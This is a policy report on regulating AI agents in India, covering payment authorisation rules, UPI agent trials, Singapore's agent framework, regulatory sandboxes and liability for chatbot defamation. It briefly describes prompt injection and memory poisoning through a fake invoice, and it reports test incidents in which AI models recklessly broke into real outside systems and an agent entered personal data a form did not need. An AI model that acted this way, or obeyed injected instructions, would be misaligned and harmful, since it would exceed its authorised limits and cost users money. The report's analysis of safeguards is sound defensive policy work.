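A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent uses the same kind of model but connects it to tools that act on other systems. The result of each step goes back into the model and affects the next step, so an agent that misreads the date early on while booking a train to Chennai can buy a ticket for the wrong day.

Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time.

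The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that may use any website but must ask before each click has a large action-space and little autonomy. One that sorts a folder of receipts unsupervised has a lot of autonomy but can do very little damage, because its action-space is small. A law that regulated only autonomy would therefore miss much of the risk.

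Agents also need credentials, and the simplest method is to let them use the customer's own, but then the bank's records show her making every payment. In a speech published on 7 December 2026, the RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, asked how a bank could distinguish a payment the customer had authorised from one in which an agent used her genuine credentials to do something she did not intend. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports that he did not object to autonomy itself, but wanted banks to set and enforce limits on what an agent may do and let customers revoke its authority.

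Finally, an agent may follow instructions that a stranger has put in a web page, such as an order to send the money to a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can happen because the model receives both the user's instructions and the page's contents as text.

### How reliable are agents?

Agents have become much more capable, but the usual measures of their ability are a poor guide to whether to trust them with a bank account. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models could complete tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At that length, a model succeeds half the time. That rate is impressive in software, where someone can test the result before using it, but it is too low for a customer who needs her electricity bill paid correctly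 every month.

Singapore's government and Google tested agents that operate a web browser the way a person would. One helped people apply for social assistance. IMDA reports that, in a significant number of cases, it entered personal details that the form did not need. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed it should use everything it had. In another test, the agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when instructed to.

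The best-documented recent incidents come from tests of hacking ability. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

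These models were told to attack something, so the incidents don't show how often a bill-paying agent would misbehave. But a working block on internet access would have prevented the break-ins, which shows that making a model unable to cross its limits is much more effective than telling it what they are.

Even a very low error rate would matter on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment network. It handled 24.51 billion payments worth 29.82 trillion rupees in August 2026, according to *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026). If agents made 1% of those payments and sent one in 10,000 to the wrong place, they would misdirect about 24,500 payments a month.

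### What the financial regulators already require

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) gave banks and payment companies until 1 April 2026 to comply with its directions on authentication. Most digital payments within India need at least two separate proofs of the customer's identity, such as a PIN and a code sent to her phone. Unless she presents a card in person, at least one proof must be unique to that payment. If a payment breaks these rules and the customer loses money, her bank must repay her in full.

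The directions exempt small contactless payments, road tolls and a few other cases. The exemption that matters most for agents covers recurring payments the customer has approved in advance through an "e-mandate". The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), issued in April, sets the conditions:

- The customer registers the mandate with an extra proof of identity. It must have an end date, and if the amounts vary, she can set a maximum for each payment.
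- After the first payment, payments of up to 15,000 rupees need no further proof. The limit is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills.
- In most cases, the bank must notify her at least 24 hours before each payment, naming the merchant and the amount. She can cancel that payment or the whole mandate.
- The bank must notify her again afterwards and explain how to complain.

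The RBI wrote its e-mandate rules for subscriptions and regular bills, but they are also a good starting point for limits on agents. They suit an agent that pays the same electricity company every month, but not one that buys train tickets, because a one-off ticket is not a recurring payment and may sell out within 24 hours. Other spending limits that customers have set do not apply to payments under an e-mandate, so the limit has to be in the mandate itself.

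The regulators' documents on AI itself are less exact. The RBI committee's August 2025 report, known as FREE-AI (Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence), sets out the seven principles that MeitY used three months later in the AI Governance Guidelines. It recommends that financial firms adopt a board-approved AI policy and arrange human oversight before they let a system make financial decisions on its own, especially where the risk is medium or high. A bank could follow the whole report and still not know whether an agent needs the customer's approval to make a 20,000-rupee payment.

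SEBI's June 2025 proposals for the securities markets would make senior managers responsible for AI models, require testing and continued monitoring, and require firms to tell clients when AI affects them directly, as in investment advice. Disclosure does little to limit the effect of many agents acting at the same time. If 50,000 investors told the same model to sell a share when it fell by 5%, their orders would arrive almost simultaneously and push the price down further. Swaminathan also raised agents' effects on the wider financial system.

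### Trials of payments by agents

AI agents already make payments in India, mostly small ones. In October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, began a trial with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay that let people shop through ChatGPT. The trial uses Reserve Pay, a UPI feature that lets a customer set money aside for a particular merchant (Onmanorama, 2025). Two banks took part, and the online grocer BigBasket was among the first merchants.

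In an example from Razorpay, a user asks for the ingredients of a Thai vegetable curry for four. The agent searches BigBasket's catalogue and presents options, and the user confirms the order once. But the companies wanted to find out how agents could "autonomously complete transactions on behalf of users", according to Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments*. A trial in which people confirm each order can reveal little about what happens without confirmation. Razorpay and NPCI later started a similar trial with Anthropic's Claude, but gave no date for a wider launch, The Paypers reported.

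Pine Labs, another payments company, dropped the confirmation in June 2026. Under its system, P3P, the customer authorises the agent once, and the agent then "browses, selects, negotiates, and pays", according to *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). The first business to use it was Gullak, a digital gold platform whose customers can tell an agent to buy gold at a target price. A target price does not limit how much gold the agent buys, so the customer depends on the cap in her mandate. An agent probably could not catch a brief fall in the price if it had to give 24 hours' notice, unless P3P relies on a kind of mandate that the notice rule does not cover.

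NPCI has been working on the Unified Agent Protocol, a national system that would let agents make small payments without approval for each one. Three unnamed sources described the plan to Reuters, whose report Deccan Chronicle published as *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). The system would build on Reserve Pay and on UPI Circle, which lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else. Banks currently let a customer set aside up to $105.44 (presumably 10,000 rupees) for up to 90 days, according to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026). NPCI could change both limits for agents.

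NPCI planned to launch the protocol at a Mumbai conference on 10 September but told the industry late the previous evening that it was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five unnamed people who said NPCI was awaiting regulatory clearance. NPCI was expected to spend a few months on concerns such as user protection and liability for agents' errors, and then ask the RBI for approval again. One of the five called for "enforceable guidelines" because the existing ones assume human users. Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference in October said adoption would depend on verifying agents' identities and permissions.

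The delay suggests that the RBI can hold back a national system for agent payments without an AI Act. It is less clear whether the RBI has power over an AI company whose agent operates the customer's phone, because its directions apply to payment system providers and participants, and such a company might be neither.

### A wrong transfer

Suppose Asha tells an agent to pay her restaurant's bills when they are due. She gives it access to her email and an account holding 180,000 rupees. In November it correctly pays 12,400 rupees for electricity, 8,600 for gas and 14,500 to her vegetable supplier, a total of 35,500. On the 28th a fraudster who knows the supplier's name emails an invoice for 48,000 rupees with new payment details. The agent treats it as another bill and pays.

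| Safeguard | What happens | Asha's loss in rupees |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent pays the invoice | 48,000 |
| Cap of 15,000 per payment | The bank blocks the payment, but the agent may split it into three payments of 15,000 and one of 3,000 | 0 or 48,000 |
| The same cap, plus 50,000 a month in total | Only 14,500 of the month's allowance is left | At most 14,500 |
| Approval for every new payee | Asha receives a request before any money moves | 0 if she refuses, 48,000 if she approves without checking |
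| A log, but no other safeguard | The agent pays, and Asha can see why | 48,000, unless the bank recovers some of it |

The caps protect Asha only if the bank or the payment network enforces them. If the cap is only written in the agent's instructions, the fake invoice could include an instruction to ignore it. IMDA describes a stronger arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action by the agent against her authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

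Whether Asha approves the payment depends on what she sees. She could easily say yes to "Pay vegetable supplier 48,000 rupees?" during the lunch rush, but "New account. You usually pay this supplier 14,500 rupees" would probably make her stop.

A log would help the bank trace the money before it was all gone, though it would not have prevented the payment. It would also help show whether the error began with Asha's instruction, the forged email or the agent, which matters in deciding who pays for the loss. The company that built the agent might be liable, so it should not hold the only copy of the log.

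The e-mandate rules would probably have protected Asha, because a payment of 48,000 rupees to a vegetable supplier needs an extra proof of identity and a day's notice. But they would not have helped if she had given the agent her PIN and let it read the codes on her phone. The bank would then have seen a normal payment with two valid proofs, and the duty to repay her in full might not have applied. An AI Act could close this gap by forbidding companies to ask for or store customers' PINs and codes, and requiring them to use delegated access, which the customer can limit and revoke.

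### What Singapore asks of companies

An Indian law could borrow from the framework for AI agents that Singapore launched in January 2026 and revised in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by Singapore's digital ministry, describes the framework as guidance. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

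The first of the framework's four parts is about limiting risk before a company deploys an agent. The company should consider how serious a mistake would be, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it. It should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and be able to take the agent offline. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department, and no wider permissions than the person it works for.

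The framework's section on accountability recommends that companies decide who is responsible for what, among their own staff and in contracts with suppliers. It also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments. But people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them, so the framework recommends keeping requests short and clear. It also recommends checking how quickly approvers answer and how often they reject something, because very few rejections may mean that they aren't reading the requests.

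IMDA prefers technical barriers to instructions. If an agent should not use a tool, the company should block the tool instead of instructing the agent not to use it. Companies should also test how agents carry out whole tasks, not only their final answers, introduce agents gradually, and keep failure logs that nobody can delete. IMDA also says users should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who rely on agents should keep enough skill to do the work themselves if the agent fails.

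One of the framework's case studies would be a good model for a law. Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles the safest 60% alone, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. Similarly, a bank could let an agent read balances and pay known billers up to a set limit, require approval for new payees, and bar it from handling loans or changing the customer's registered phone number.

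### Which parts could become Indian law?

A regulator could enforce the recommendations that it can check from outside the company. Parliament or the RBI could require agents that make payments to have their own identity, so that a bank statement shows which payments an agent made. They could also require spending caps that the agent cannot change, human approval for named actions, a log, and a way for the user to cut off the agent's access immediately. An inspector could test most of these in an afternoon, for example by telling an agent to exceed its cap.

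"Meaningful" human oversight would be much harder to enforce. An approver who rejects only one request in 500 may be careless, or the agent may be very good, so a regulator could not fairly fine a company on that figure alone. A regulator could easily check whether a company has documented a risk assessment, but a duty to assess risks may produce little beyond the documents. Training employees and keeping up their skills are sensible practices, but they would make poor legal duties because nobody can say how much is enough.

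As with defences against hacking, an Act would add the most outside finance, where no regulator like the RBI or SEBI imposes such duties. Chambers expects agents that carry out workplace decisions on their own to create further accountability problems, and no Indian regulator oversees employers as the RBI oversees banks.

### What may an agent remember?

Some agents keep information only for the length of a task, while others carry it from one task to the next. A longer memory saves the user from repeating that she prefers a lower berth, but it also gives thieves more information to steal. IMDA also warns of "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information for later use. A fraudster might get an agent to remember a false account number for Asha's supplier, and the agent would then send next month's payment to the fraudster.

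Existing law covers part of this. Once the DPDP Act's main duties start in May 2027, companies will be able to use the personal data their agents remember only for the purpose it was collected for, and will have to erase it when that purpose has ended unless another law requires them to keep it. If Asha supplied an identity document to book a train, the company would need a new legal basis for using it to book a hotel. The RBI is stricter about card numbers. Since October 2022, only the card's issuer and the card network have been allowed to store them, and other companies in the payment chain must use a substitute number called a token. An AI Act could extend the ban on storing card numbers to agent companies outside the payment chain.

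A vague purpose could defeat the data protection rule. If Asha agreed that a company could use her data "to act as your personal assistant", almost any later use would fit that purpose. The law could instead let agents remember ordinary preferences by default but require separate permission to keep identity documents, health information and financial records, with an expiry date for each.

Deletion also conflicts with logging. Asha and her bank need a record of the 48,000-rupee payment, and the DPDP Rules require companies to keep certain logs for at least a year. One solution is for the company to store the log separately from the agent's memory and keep it for disputes, without letting the agent consult it for new tasks or training models on it. Terminal 3 avoids much of the problem by never showing its payroll agent any salaries or bank details. The agent works with reference codes, and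 the secure hardware does the calculations.

### Agents in public services

Fully autonomous agents seem to be rare in Indian government, but several services already automate the steps an agent would take. IRCTC, the state-owned company that sells train tickets, has a chatbot called AskDisha that can book and cancel them. The Employees' Provident Fund Organisation, which manages workers' retirement savings, uses software to settle many withdrawal claims without an official. When the government extended this system in 2024, it said claims the software could not validate would go to officials for further checks instead of failing automatically.

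That arrangement is right because a worker may be unable to pay for an operation if software wrongly refuses her withdrawal, whereas a wrong approval lets her have her own savings too early.

The state of Telangana used software called Samagra Vedika, which combines government records about each household, to help decide who qualified for subsidised food. According to *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an Al Jazeera investigation, the state cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 without notifying the families. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancellations. Under the National Food Security Act, 2013, people who lose a ration card can complain to a district officer and then to a state food commission, but this right helps little if they learn of the decision only when a shopkeeper turns them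 away.

Samagra Vedika is not an agent, but an agent that could gather the records, cancel the card and close the file would make the same mistakes faster, with fewer officials able to notice. A law could therefore let agents approve benefits but require a named official to decide any refusal, reduction or cancellation. The family should receive the reasons and the records behind them before the benefit stops. Some people would keep a benefit a few weeks longer than they should, which would cost little for a food ration but more for a business subsidy.

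The official must also have the time and authority to disagree with the software. In July 2026 IAPP praised a measure "at the top of the judicial pyramid" as India's clearest statement yet that a human must stay in the loop. Judges are used to rejecting what others put before them, but a clerk with 200 files to finish by evening will usually agree with the software.

The law would also need to limit how long AI agents in public services can store personal data, because the DPDP Act exempts government bodies from its duty to erase it. Otherwise, a welfare department's AI agent could keep a family's records indefinitely, and other departments might find new uses for them.

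### The case against limiting autonomy

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, which makes it hard to write a law about agents. A broad definition of autonomy would include a standing instruction to pay the rent, which runs every month without anyone's approval and involves no AI. A company could easily avoid a narrow definition by adding a "Continue" button that everyone presses and calling its agent supervised. Limits on actions largely avoid the problem, since a 15,000-rupee cap on payments works whether an advanced model or a simple timer makes them.

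Limits can also block services that people need. Seth suggests that an agent could pay an electricity bill when it falls due or keep the week's groceries under 2,000 rupees, and thinks elderly people and small businesses could benefit. If a woman with poor eyesight had to read and type a code for every purchase, an agent would save her little effort. She might give her PIN to a neighbour instead, which is probably riskier than using an agent with a spending cap.

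More approvals do not always make an agent safer either. Someone who receives 60 requests a week will read the first few carefully and approve the rest by habit, including any that should be refused. After the first phase of its own rollout, Singapore's government technology agency reduced the burden on approvers by letting its coding agents run some commands without asking, inside an isolated environment where they could do little harm.

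These objections are persuasive against a general limit on autonomy, or a rule that a person must approve everything. They are much weaker against requiring a person to confirm a short list of actions that are hard to reverse, such as taking out a loan, paying a large sum to a new account or stopping someone's pension. Confirming one of these takes a minute and can prevent a mistake that could take months to undo.

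The list could go in an Act, but the amounts should not. The RBI used circulars to raise its general limit for e-mandate payments without extra authentication from 2,000 rupees in 2019 to 15,000 in 2022. If Parliament had written the first figure into a statute, it would have had to amend it for each increase.

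## What would regulatory sandboxes test, and what have existing ones shown?

Before letting AI agents pay up to 15,000 rupees without asking customers for approval each time, the RBI could test the limit on a few thousand customers and measure how much money they lost. A regulatory sandbox is meant for such trials. India's financial sandboxes have helped a small number of products towards the market, but the regulators have published almost nothing about whether customers lost money during the tests. An AI sandbox would also need rules that the existing ones lack, because an AI model can change during a test.

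### From application to exit

RBI's *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) is the obvious Indian model. A start-up applying to test an app that pays bills by voice command, for example, must be a company or partnership registered in India with a net worth of at least 1 million rupees, and its directors need satisfactory credit histories. The app must be ready for the market, since the RBI supplies neither test data nor a technical platform. The start-up must also show that the app fills a gap and benefits consumers or the industry, that an existing rule blocks it, or that a necessary rule doesn't exist yet.

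| Stage | Usual length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | One month | The RBI checks that the start-up is eligible |
| Assessment | Up to six weeks | The RBI examines the technology and its security, and considers which rules to relax |
| Test design | Six weeks | The two sides settle what to measure and what limits to set |
| Testing | Up to five months | The start-up serves real customers and reports every two weeks |
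| Evaluation | One month | The RBI decides whether the product is viable |

The limits usually matter most to customers. They can cover the trial's dates, the number and type of customers, the size of each transaction and how much customers can lose.

The RBI may relax requirements on liquidity, board composition, management experience and track record, but not those on privacy, transaction security or customer identity checks. Most of the listed relaxations concern the company rather than the product. They would help a young firm that lacks a bank's capital, but a trial in which an agent skipped the second proof of identity for a payment might not qualify, because that rule is about security.

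The relaxations end when the test does. The start-up must then settle its obligations to customers and remove them from the trial. If it wants to launch, it must comply with the ordinary rules. The RBI can close a test early, for example after a data breach or if the start-up misled it.

SEBI is more restrictive about who may enter. Under its *Revised Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2021), only a firm already registered with SEBI can be the main applicant. An outside start-up therefore needs a registered partner, which takes sole responsibility for the test. In the first of two stages, the firm tests with a small group of users for at least 90 days before it can ask for a larger group. The whole test lasts up to twelve months unless SEBI extends it. This suits AI better than the RBI's single testing phase because the regulator can examine problems in the first group before allowing the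 test to expand.

### The record in India

The RBI has run its sandbox since 2019, mostly for groups of applicants called cohorts, each usually focused on one theme. The figures below come from the RBI's *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026) and go up to 31 March 2026.

| Theme | Applications | Admitted | Successful exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail payments | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-border payments | 27 | 8 | 4 |
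| Lending to small businesses | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Financial fraud | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Any theme | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Applications outside the cohorts | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 134 | 37 | 21 |

The RBI admitted about 28% of applications, and 57% of the products it admitted had exited successfully. The first cohort did best, with all six of its products exiting successfully. The fifth, which was open to any theme, did worst.

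That fifth cohort included a product close to those an AI law would address. According to RBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2024), Connectingdot Consultancy was to test a tool that predicted loan defaults, sorted loans by risk and gave reasons for a borrower's default. A year later, RBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2025) named one viable product from the cohort, a system for financing small suppliers, and did not explain why the other four were left out. The default predictor may have been inaccurate, or the company may have failed to find a bank willing to use it. Other lenders and anyone drafting an AI law would learn very different things from those two outcomes.

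The announcement came more than 21 months after the RBI opened the cohort. An AI company would probably have replaced its model several times by then.

In April 2025 the RBI began accepting applications on any theme all year round, and the RBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2025) suggested topics including AI, new methods of credit scoring and voice services for disabled people. By the following March, applications outside the cohorts had doubled from 11 to 22, but the RBI had admitted only one more product. The governor, Sanjay Malhotra, still recommends using the sandbox. In September 2026 he urged fintech companies to test their assumptions under supervision before they grow, according to IANS's *Fintechs should not outrun regulation, transparency can enable faster, durable scale* (2026).

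SEBI's sandbox has admitted only one applicant in four years, so SEBI can't have learned much from it. SEBI's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) lists 13 applications up to 26 December 2024. SEBI rejected six, the applicants withdrew six, and SEBI approved one, a plan by the mutual fund industry's association to train new distributors. One of the withdrawn applications was for a system that would let small investors do limited algorithmic trading. Tiwari's *Two years on, Sebi's sandbox initiative yet to find its feet* reports that industry figures blamed restrictive rules, a conservative attitude to new ideas and poor coordination between regulators. Rejected applicants are not neutral judges, though, and some of the ideas may have deserved rejection.

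Neither set of figures includes complaints, customers' losses, compensation or insurance claims. A "successful exit" means that the RBI found a product viable within the limits of its test, not that a bank adopted it or that customers were better off than similar people who never used it. The trials probably did little harm, because they involved so few products and had such tight limits, but the published record can't confirm this.

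### Evidence from Britain and the European Union

The best evidence from abroad is on whether sandboxes help companies raise money. Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after they entered, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The regulator picks promising firms that might have attracted investors anyway, but the results held up when firms in early cohorts were compared with firms that got in later, and with similar firms that never took part.

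This is fairly good evidence that the British sandbox helped companies, but not that it helped customers, who do not benefit merely because a lender has found investors. Part of the effect may also come from investors treating admission as an endorsement, which would be a worry if the regulator had only agreed to let a product be tested.

The European Union's sandboxes are meant specifically for AI. The AI Act requires every member state to set one up, alone or with others. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline from August 2026 into 2027, so there are few results to learn from yet. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025. The European sandboxes also differ from the RBI's in covering the development and training of a system before it reaches the market, as well as tests in real conditions. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in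 good faith are protected from fines under the Act, though not from claims by people they harm.

### Why AI needs a different kind of trial

Errors in a payments trial show up quickly because customers usually notice when money doesn't reach the right account. But if a loan-screening tool wrongly refuses someone, she may never know, and the lender will never find out whether she would have repaid. A five-month test can also miss wrong approvals, since a borrower with a one-year loan can default in the tenth month.

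The product may also change during the test, because many companies build on a model that another firm runs and updates. SEBI requires its approval for material changes during the first stage. An AI sandbox should treat a new version of the model as a material change even when the company's software stays the same, and should require the company to record which version produced each decision.

Language is a further difficulty, particularly in India. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses loans to 4% of creditworthy applicants who speak Hindi, 4% of those who speak Marathi and 12% of those who speak Tamil. If the groups are equal in size, the overall rate is 6.7%, which might look tolerable. A regulator who saw only that figure would miss that creditworthy Tamil speakers were three times as likely to be refused as Hindi or Marathi speakers.

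Some of this testing doesn't need real customers. In June 2025 SEBI proposed that firms test AI models in an environment separate from the live one before using them, according to AZB & Partners. The RBI committee behind the FREE-AI report recommended an "AI innovation sandbox" where firms could build and test AI tools under controlled conditions, and the RBI planned to take the first steps towards one in 2026–27. A company could test its model there on old or invented loan applications and find the Tamil problem before anyone was refused a loan.

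### A trial of a loan-screening tool

For example, a lender might want to use an AI tool for loans of up to 20,000 rupees. The tool would interview applicants by phone in Hindi, Marathi or Tamil and read their bank statements. A sandbox trial would admit at most 1,500 applicants.

For the first 900 applicants, 300 in each language, a loan officer decides every application without seeing the tool's recommendation, and the lender compares the two afterwards. Suppose the officers approve 200 people in each language, and the regulator would accept a tool that refused 5% of them, or 10 out of 200. Chance alone can move that number up or down, so the trial stops if the tool would have refused 18 of the 200 in any one language.

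A tool with a true error rate of 5% would reach 18 errors only about 1.2% of the time, so testing three languages carries a roughly 4% chance of stopping a tool that is good enough. A tool that fails 12% of Tamil speakers would be caught more than 90% of the time. The test would be much weaker with only 50 approved applicants in each language, so a regulator should set the sample sizes in advance rather than admit whoever turns up.

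If the tool passes, it can approve loans by itself for the remaining 600 applicants, but an officer still decides every case it would refuse. The lender bears the losses on bad loans and knows before it starts that the most it could lose is 12 million rupees, if all 600 people borrowed the maximum and repaid nothing. If the supplier updates the model, the lender first runs the new version on the 900 saved applications, with the applicants' permission, and goes back to the first stage if the results are worse.

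This design assumes the officers are correct, so if they are prejudiced against street vendors, a tool that copies them will still score very well. The lender could have a second officer review a sample of refusals, and the regulator should follow the approved loans until they are due, even if the trial has ended by then.

### Who bears the risk?

Sandboxes can let companies experiment on people who did not really choose to take part. The usual safeguard is consent. The RBI requires companies to tell customers about the risks and the available compensation, preferably in a language they understand, and to let them leave the test. The company stays liable to its customers and must carry insurance until three months after it exits the sandbox.

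These are serious protections, but they work better for payments than for decisions about people. Someone who needs money for a hospital bill will agree to almost any form of screening. Insurance can replace a lost payment, but it is unlikely to cover a wrongly refused loan. SEBI's consent form also has users acknowledge that they may lose their investment, that exemptions reduce their protection, and that they will claim any losses only from the firm running the test.

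Consent is weakest in public services, because a bank customer who dislikes a trial can switch banks, but a family can get a ration card only from the government. In these services, the tool should either run alongside the ordinary process without affecting it or be allowed only to speed up approvals. Officials should serve anyone who declines just as quickly. The EU's AI Act usefully requires that when high-risk systems are tested in real conditions outside a sandbox, their decisions can be reversed or disregarded. Anantam IAS adds that vulnerable people should not carry a disproportionate share of the risk, and that regulators should publish the exemptions, the combined results and their decisions at the end.

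Companies already experiment on the public whenever they launch a product, usually with no cap on users or losses. As defenders of sandboxes can argue, this is a good reason to prefer a supervised trial to an ordinary launch, but it does little to justify relaxing a rule that was protecting people.

### When would a regulator need an Act?

Many AI trials need no new law. If no rule forbids the loan-screening tool, the lender can test it now under the RBI's supervision. If one of the RBI's own directions is the obstacle, the RBI can relax it. But if the obstacle is in an Act of Parliament, neither a regulator nor the government can suspend it unless Parliament has given them the power to do so.

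The RBI's document is unclear about which requirements the sandbox can relax. It says the sandbox "cannot provide any legal waivers" and includes statutory requirements among those that companies must always meet, but it also lists "statutory restrictions" among the things the RBI might relax. The safest reading is that the RBI can relax only its own rules. SEBI amended its regulations in 2020 so that it could grant exemptions from them.

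Parliament has gone further in telecommunications law. Section 27 of the Telecommunications Act, 2023 lets the central government create sandboxes, and the rules for them came into force on 21 October 2026. The government can now exempt a trial from parts of that Act and, after consulting the telecom regulator, from parts of the regulator's own statute, according to Business Standard's *Centre notifies new telecom sandbox rules for testing emerging technologies* (2026). A trial can last up to 24 months, with extensions of up to 12 months at a time. Two years would be long enough to see whether most small loans were repaid. Users must consent beforehand and cannot be charged for taking part.

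An AI Act could give similar powers for trials that fall under several regulators or none, such as one in a state pension office. It would have to name the laws it covers, since a power to exempt companies from telecom law doesn't allow exemptions from pension rules. For personal data, the government already has a temporary power to exempt companies from parts of the DPDP Act, but it should be very reluctant to use that power for an experiment.

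The telecom rules would be a bad model for disclosure. Participants must keep their tests and results confidential, and the government can choose whether to publish general information. If Parliament allows a regulator to waive a law that protects people, it should also require the regulator to publish which provision it waived, how many people took part, how many complained and how much they lost.

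## Who would be liable when an AI system causes harm?

Under present Indian law, the company that offers an AI system to the public is probably the easiest party to sue when the system harms someone. This is uncertain because no general statute assigns liability for AI, and the courts have not finally decided whether safe harbour can cover a chatbot. The planned law could settle both points, but it would do little for most victims unless it also made small claims cheaper to bring.

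### Why safe harbour fits chatbots badly

Safe harbour protects services that carry other people's content without selecting or changing it, but a chatbot composes its answers. If someone asks about Asha, the restaurant owner in Pune, the model repeatedly picks a likely next word based on the question and patterns in its training text. It may produce a sentence saying she went to prison for fraud, even if nobody has ever written that about her. This makes it hard for the company to argue that it was only carrying someone else's content.

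The company could reply that the user started the exchange and was the only person to receive the answer. Both facts help it under section 79, but it must also show that it did not select or modify the content. It could also argue that a model's output derives from text other people wrote. Scroll's 2024 article *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* quotes a good counterargument, that a chatbot learns from millions of people's opinions, so its response isn't third-party information. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Scroll there was no consensus on whether chatbots were publishers or intermediaries.

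The case for protection is stronger when the user supplies the accusation. If Vikram, Asha's former employee, tells a chatbot to write a post saying that she went to prison, the chatbot works much like a word processor. An AI search tool that copies a sentence from a newspaper and links to it is close to an ordinary search engine, which the IT Act lists as an intermediary. One chatbot can do all of this in a single conversation, so classifying the whole product as an intermediary or not would produce odd results.

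The Calcutta High Court considered the issue when IndiaMART, an online marketplace for businesses, complained that ChatGPT left out links to its site. The court refused to order OpenAI to include them and, according to Mohapatra's *Generative AI* (2026), did not regard the omission as a trademark injury. Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief Edition 4* (2026) reports the court's preliminary view that ChatGPT's generative functions may place it closer to an "originator" than to a passive intermediary. The IT Act defines an originator as someone who generates or sends an electronic message, and the definition excludes intermediaries. On that view, OpenAI could not claim safe harbour for an answer ChatGPT had generated. But the court also said that the classification was complex and needed fuller technical and expert evidence.

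Ministers have sometimes spoken as if AI companies had safe harbour protection that they could lose. In November 2023, one minister wrote that people harmed by biased AI models could go to the police and that section 79 would not protect the companies, according to Business Standard. The newspaper itself described Google's chatbot, then called Bard, as an intermediary.

### What the government told Parliament

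In the 2026 monsoon session, Manish Tewari, the member of Parliament for Chandigarh, asked whether generative AI systems, including chatbots, were intermediaries. He also asked whether the government would issue separate guidelines to distinguish AI that helps users reach other people's content from AI that generates its own.

Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, said in a written reply on 29 July that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, Outlook India reported. He called the IT Act technology-neutral, meaning it applies to AI as it does to any other computer system. He addressed separate guidelines only by referring to the usual procedures for new measures, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

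The reply is legally sound but does little to tell a developer whether its chatbot is protected. Tewari's distinction would be a better starting point. A rule could protect the parts of an answer that quote an identified source and link to it, and treat the rest as the company's own words. Companies might respond by filling their answers with quotations from unreliable websites, so the rule would also have to make them remove a quotation once a court had found it false.

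### One false accusation and four possible defendants

Four parties may be involved when AI causes harm. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it to the public in a product, the user prompts it, and the platform hosts what the user posts.

Suppose a website that rates small businesses runs a chatbot on a model it rents from an American developer. Ravi, a vegetable wholesaler, asks it whether he can safely supply Asha on credit. The chatbot answers that she spent two years in prison for fraud, because the model has confused her with another woman of the same name. Ravi stops her credit and posts a screenshot of the answer on a social network.

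| Party | IT Act | Defamation law | Consumer Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Safe harbour doubtful | Possible, but it may deny having published the answer | Weak claim, since Asha is not its customer |
| Deployer (the website) | Safe harbour doubtful | Strongest claim, since it gave Ravi the answer | Possible action over misleading advertising, but probably no compensation for Asha |
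| User (Ravi) | No safe harbour for his own post | Liable for repeating the accusation unless he has a defence | None, since he sold no service |
| Platform | Protected if it meets its duties | Little risk until it loses that protection | Weak claim, since Asha did not pay for the post |

The IT Act matters here mainly as a possible defence. It contains no offence of defamation, and its labelling rules do not cover text.

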